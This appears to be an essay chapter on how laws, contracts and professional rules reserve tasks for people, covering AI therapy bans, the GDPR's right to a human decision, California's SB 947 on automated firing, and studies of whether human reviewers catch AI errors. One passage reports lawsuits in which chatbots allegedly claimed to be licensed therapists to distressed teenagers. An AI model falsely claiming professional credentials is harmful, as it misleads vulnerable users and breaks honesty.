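The right safeguard depends on why people want a human to do the task. If the objection is that people might feel deceived, as with a memoir or a letter of sympathy, disclosing the use of AI resolves most of it. If some people prefer a human and others don't, a right to choose respects both groups, provided the human option isn't so slow or expensive that only a few can use it. Human review suits decisions where AI makes mistakes that a person could catch, and it should be accompanied by figures on how often reviewers change the result.

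A ban makes most sense where a single mistake or abuse could be disastrous and the people affected can't refuse, as with killing or imprisonment. Expulsion is less extreme, so the school might let AI gather the evidence and close cases where nothing happened, but require a person to hear the boy's side before expelling him. A person would still make the decision that could harm the boy most, and this takes far less staff time than having a person handle every minor complaint.

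A ban can also be difficult to repeal, because the people whose jobs it protects will defend it. If lawmakers ban AI from a task because it makes too many mistakes, they could have the ban expire after two or three years unless new tests show that AI still makes too many. A ban on machines that choose whom to kill shouldn't expire like this, because greater accuracy would answer only one of the objections to such machines.

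## How laws, contracts and professions reserve tasks for people

A public school in Nevada may use AI to organise a counsellor's files, but not to do the counsellor's mental health work with pupils. Under new European rules, a delivery platform may let software allocate orders, but a person has to decide whether to close a courier's account. Such rules usually reserve particular tasks within a job rather than the whole job. They differ in whether a person must do the task, make the final decision, review a decision on request or supervise the system.

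### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois passed the model that several other states have followed. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. This includes therapy through internet-based AI. Licensed therapists may use AI themselves, but they may not let it:

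- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The act defines therapeutic communication to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so it explicitly reserves the emotional part of the work for people.

AI may still do support work, such as scheduling appointments, processing bills and drafting messages about practical arrangements. It may also write up therapy notes, find referrals, and look for trends in anonymised data if a professional reviews the results. If a therapist wants AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and consent to its use. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The therapist remains fully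 responsible, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

These limits don't match what AI does well or badly. AI may draft a plan for a client's next ten sessions if the therapist approves it, but it may not tell the therapist that the client sounds more depressed than in the spring, even if the therapist would check. AI recognises feelings fairly well, and planning a course of treatment arguably takes more judgement. A ban on emotion detection could make sense as a privacy rule, but the act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers.

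The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is stricter for clinicians, who may not use AI in treating a patient directly. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling and managing session notes, but must check the accuracy of any notes it produces. Companies may not offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or let a system present itself as a therapist. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation.

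The number of states that ban AI therapy depends on what counts as a ban. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide on an app maker's website, found four states that prohibit offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. Moen left out laws that could not be read on an official site, which may be why Colorado and Maine are missing. Tennessee bars companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional but doesn't reserve the task for people. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and forbids their makers from selling what users type.

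### What the therapy bans miss

Illinois and Nevada both exempt self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care. Someone in Illinois who asks a general chatbot about panic attacks is therefore probably getting help legally, provided the company doesn't present it as therapy. But a company that built a chatbot to treat panic disorder and tested it in trials could not sell it as therapy there. The bans could thus push people from products that have been tested as treatment towards products that haven't.

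The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the state could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Trials so far have had mixed results, so "safe and effective" assumes too much. But the objection does point to a fault in both laws, which give a company no way to earn permission by showing that its product works.

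A Californian bill would have allowed AI to communicate therapeutically with patients if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it for that use, according to *SB 903* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as it stood in July. The bill also divided responsibility sensibly. A clinic that required its therapists to use an AI tool would have had to make sure they used it properly, but if a therapist chose the tool, the therapist would have had that duty.

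The state's hospital and medical associations replied that licensing law already prohibits AI from delivering psychotherapy, and that the bill would restrict screening tools that direct patients to the right care. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

### The European right to a human decision

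Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

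Courts have made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person at the end. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even though the bank formally decides. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud.

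The right may be getting weaker, though. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and allows most significant automated decisions, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter rules for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

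The EU's 2024 directive on platform work gives stronger protection to couriers, drivers and others who get jobs through an app. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The people who supervise the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

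Under the GDPR's contract exception, software may close a courier's account, and the courier can then ask for a person to intervene. The directive requires a person to decide before the courier loses any income, so the courier doesn't have to know about the right or find the time to use it.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates systems, not single decisions. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers, and when courts use it to help research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for the tendency to trust their output too much, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The employer or court must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

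None of this requires a person to decide every case. A company could let software reject job applicants while a trained employee monitors the pattern of rejections, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still entitle each applicant to more human involvement. The act's introductory text is stricter for courts, where AI may support judges but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

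The duties for these uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A related ban, in force since February 2025, prohibits employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Automated firing in California

California's legislature first passed a broad bill on automated management, SB 7, in September 2025. It covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labour federation, argued for it by saying "Bosses should have souls", and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, warned that some systems had led employers to fire people by mistake. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected that the bill imposed notification duties on businesses "using even the most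 innocuous tools" and failed to address misuse directly, HR Dive reports.

McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's summary written before the signing, sets out how it works:

1. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of an automated system's output.
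2. An employer that relies primarily on the output must have a person corroborate it, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews.
3. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not act on it.
4. The worker must receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision, with a contact for questions.

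The rules start on 1 July 2027, and a violation may bring a civil penalty of $500. The penalty is small for a large employer, but the Labor Commissioner can also order it to give a worker their job back. The rules' effect will depend largely on the word "primarily", because a manager who says the software's score was one factor among several doesn't have to corroborate it, and a dismissed worker will find it hard to show otherwise. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

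The new law's review requirement doesn't cover hiring, although SB 7 would have. State regulations against discrimination have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025, but applicants rejected without discrimination have no right to have a person read their application. This gap is odd if public opinion is the guide, because American respondents in the survey of 100 AI uses found hiring without human review fairly unacceptable.

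### Contracts and professional rules

Screenwriters and actors won limits on AI by going on strike. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract didn't count AI as a writer, so a studio couldn't use an AI draft to reduce a person's credit or pay. A studio also couldn't make writers use AI, and had to tell them if it gave them material that AI had produced. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The actors' contract of the same year required consent and payment for digital copies of a performer. It allowed wholly artificial performers, but a studio had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Both contracts still allowed studios to use AI, and mainly protected the income and credit of people it might otherwise replace.

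Professional rules usually work by holding a person responsible for the work. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It advises against using AI chatbots for legal analysis, though judges may use AI to summarise documents. California has a similar law for lawyers. According to the Governor of California's press release on laws signed in September, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work to AI, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgement. The word "fully" leaves room for a lawyer to get a complete draft from AI and edit it lightly.

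Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that nurses won a law keeping licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings. Nurses also asked for something more useful, protection for those who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, but Governor Newsom vetoed that bill. A nurse may therefore have the right to disagree with a sepsis alert but still worry about what will happen to her if she does so often.

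Merchant also describes three Californian measures that protect jobs more directly. Administrators at California State University may not replace faculty with AI, and public school employees and contractors must be human. News organisations can claim a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each additional one. The tax credit has an advantage over a ban, because taxpayers pay for the human work and anyone who prefers AI-written news can still read it.

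### The reasons lawmakers give

| Rule | What a person must do | Main demand | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Nevada therapy laws | Treat the client | Emotional | Safety and qualifications |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decide, or intervene on request | Moral | Individual rights |
| Platform work directive | Decide to suspend or dismiss | Moral | Working conditions |
| EU AI Act | Oversee hiring and court systems | Moral | Safety and rights |
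| California's SB 947 | Corroborate a dismissal | Moral | Mistakes and accountability |
| Screenwriters' contract | Write the script for credit | Novelty | Pay and credit |

Safety is the most common reason for the therapy laws. In Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, Mario Treto, who heads the department that enforces the Illinois act, spoke of computer programs generating "responses that harm patients". The Californian committee described lawsuits over teenagers who had confided in chatbots, including one who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed therapist. The chatbots in those cases were companions or general assistants, so the cases are good evidence for rules about crisis protocols and false claims, but weaker evidence against a product designed and supervised for therapy.

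The committee cited surveys of clinicians and users, but none of the general public. In one, half of psychiatrists and over 70% of counsellors worried that using AI in their field would make mental health worse. They know the work, but would also lose clients to a successful chatbot. In another, nearly half of respondents with mental health problems had used a chatbot for support, and most of those users found it helpful. The committee took its estimate that therapy chatbots work about half as well as conventional cognitive behavioural therapy from a blog called Build MVP Fast, which is a poor basis for a law on medical treatment.

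Liability comes up in nearly all the debates, usually as an argument that someone with a licence or a job title must answer for the result. The sponsors of SB 903 said that AI tools lack training, clinical judgement and "ethical accountability". If AI acquired the first two, only accountability would still justify the law.

Protecting jobs is the stated reason for these rules mainly where unions wrote them. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a group that backed the Californian labour bills, told Merchant that such policies are "wildly popular", but gave no figures.

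### Jobs the public would protect but the law doesn't

Family therapists and administrative law judges are near the top of the public's off-limits list, and some of these rules protect work that they do. The rules cover the other occupations near the top much less well. Clergy had the highest published score, but none of the rules described here reserves preaching or confession for people, and Illinois exempts religious counselling from its therapy act. An American legislature that tried to decide who may be a priest would face constitutional limits that protect religion.

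Childcare workers scored almost as high as clergy. California's rule on public school employees would cover some people who look after young children, but not nannies or private nursery staff. A likely reason for this gap is that robots can't yet do physical tasks such as changing a nappy, so nobody is selling a replacement that lawmakers feel they must stop. Athletes don't need a law either, because sports bodies decide who may compete.

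The opposite mismatch also occurs. Rules favour screenwriters, lawyers, university teachers and delivery couriers, though the public had no special role in choosing them. Each of these groups has an organisation that can bargain or lobby, or a licence that lawmakers can attach a rule to. Therapists have both. Funeral directors have licences but face little competition from software, and home carers often have neither a licence nor a union.

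Laws, contracts and professional rules give the least protection to tasks that need novel judgement. The screenwriters' contract protects the author's position rather than original thinking, and none of the rules discussed here requires a person to investigate an unprecedented fault or choose a research problem. This fits public opinion fairly well, since people seem to accept AI doing original work in laboratories.

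### Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Most of these rules assume that a person who checks an AI system's output will notice when it is wrong, but experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

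An experiment on hiring found similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates with help from a simulated AI system that favoured some racial groups. When the bias was severe, people followed the system's recommendations about 90% of the time.

Reviewers can do much better when they have information the software lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made their software show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had taken the calls and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't match what they knew.

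Judgement takes time, which employers may not allow. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject over 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. Cigna defended the process as a way to pay routine claims faster.

In the hiring experiment, biased choices fell by 13% when people first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations. The order of work may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that people followed wrong advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the recommendation. Participants liked these designs least, which suggests that people in a busy office would soon switch them off.

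From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups based on a simple questionnaire. The group determined what help a person could get. Staff had the authority to change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, listed lack of time and fear of superiors among the reasons. The figure doesn't show how many results were wrong, so staff may have been right to accept some of them. But it is very unlikely that the questionnaire put more than 99% of people in the right group.

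Reviewers can also make things worse by changing correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The reviewers correct a fifth of the mistakes, which removes 10, but they also overturn 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19, for a total of 59 mistakes. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI alone.

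As AI improves, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for requiring human review. Reviewers who have information the AI lacks may still catch mistakes, as in Allegheny County, but elsewhere the case for review will depend more on whether the people affected are owed a human's judgement.

### How a reviewer can leave the moral judgement unmade

Suppose a California warehouse uses software that recommends dismissing anyone who misses four shifts in a month without notice. A packer misses four shifts while her mother is dying. A reviewer opens her attendance record, confirms the four absences and approves the dismissal. This appears to satisfy SB 947, since the attendance record supports the software's recommendation.

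Yet nobody has considered whether a decent employer would dismiss her, even though each step was carried out correctly. The manager who set the limit at four was thinking about absence in general and had never heard of her mother. The software applied the limit. The reviewer checked a fact and may believe that the company's policy had already settled the rest.

A conscientious reviewer could make better use of the law, because the output may be "incomplete" if it leaves out the reason for the absences, and the employer is not allowed to act on incomplete output. But the reviewer would have to know about the packer's mother, and the packer gets the notice only when the company tells her that she has lost her job. A chance to explain her absences before the decision would help her more than a second review of the attendance record.

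The reviewer also has no real authority if software lowers her performance score whenever she overturns a recommendation. The European platform directive protects supervisors from punishment for doing so, and the vetoed nurses' bill would have provided similar protection in Californian hospitals.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting blame to the staff who operate it. Green proposes that an agency show that its reviewers can oversee a system before adopting it. An employer could test its own reviewers cheaply by adding invented cases to their queue. Some would contain a plain error, such as an absence recorded on a public holiday. Others, like the packer's, would have accurate data but a recommendation that a decent manager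 would reject. A reviewer who catches the holiday errors but approves the packer's dismissal is only checking data, so the company still needs someone to make the decision.
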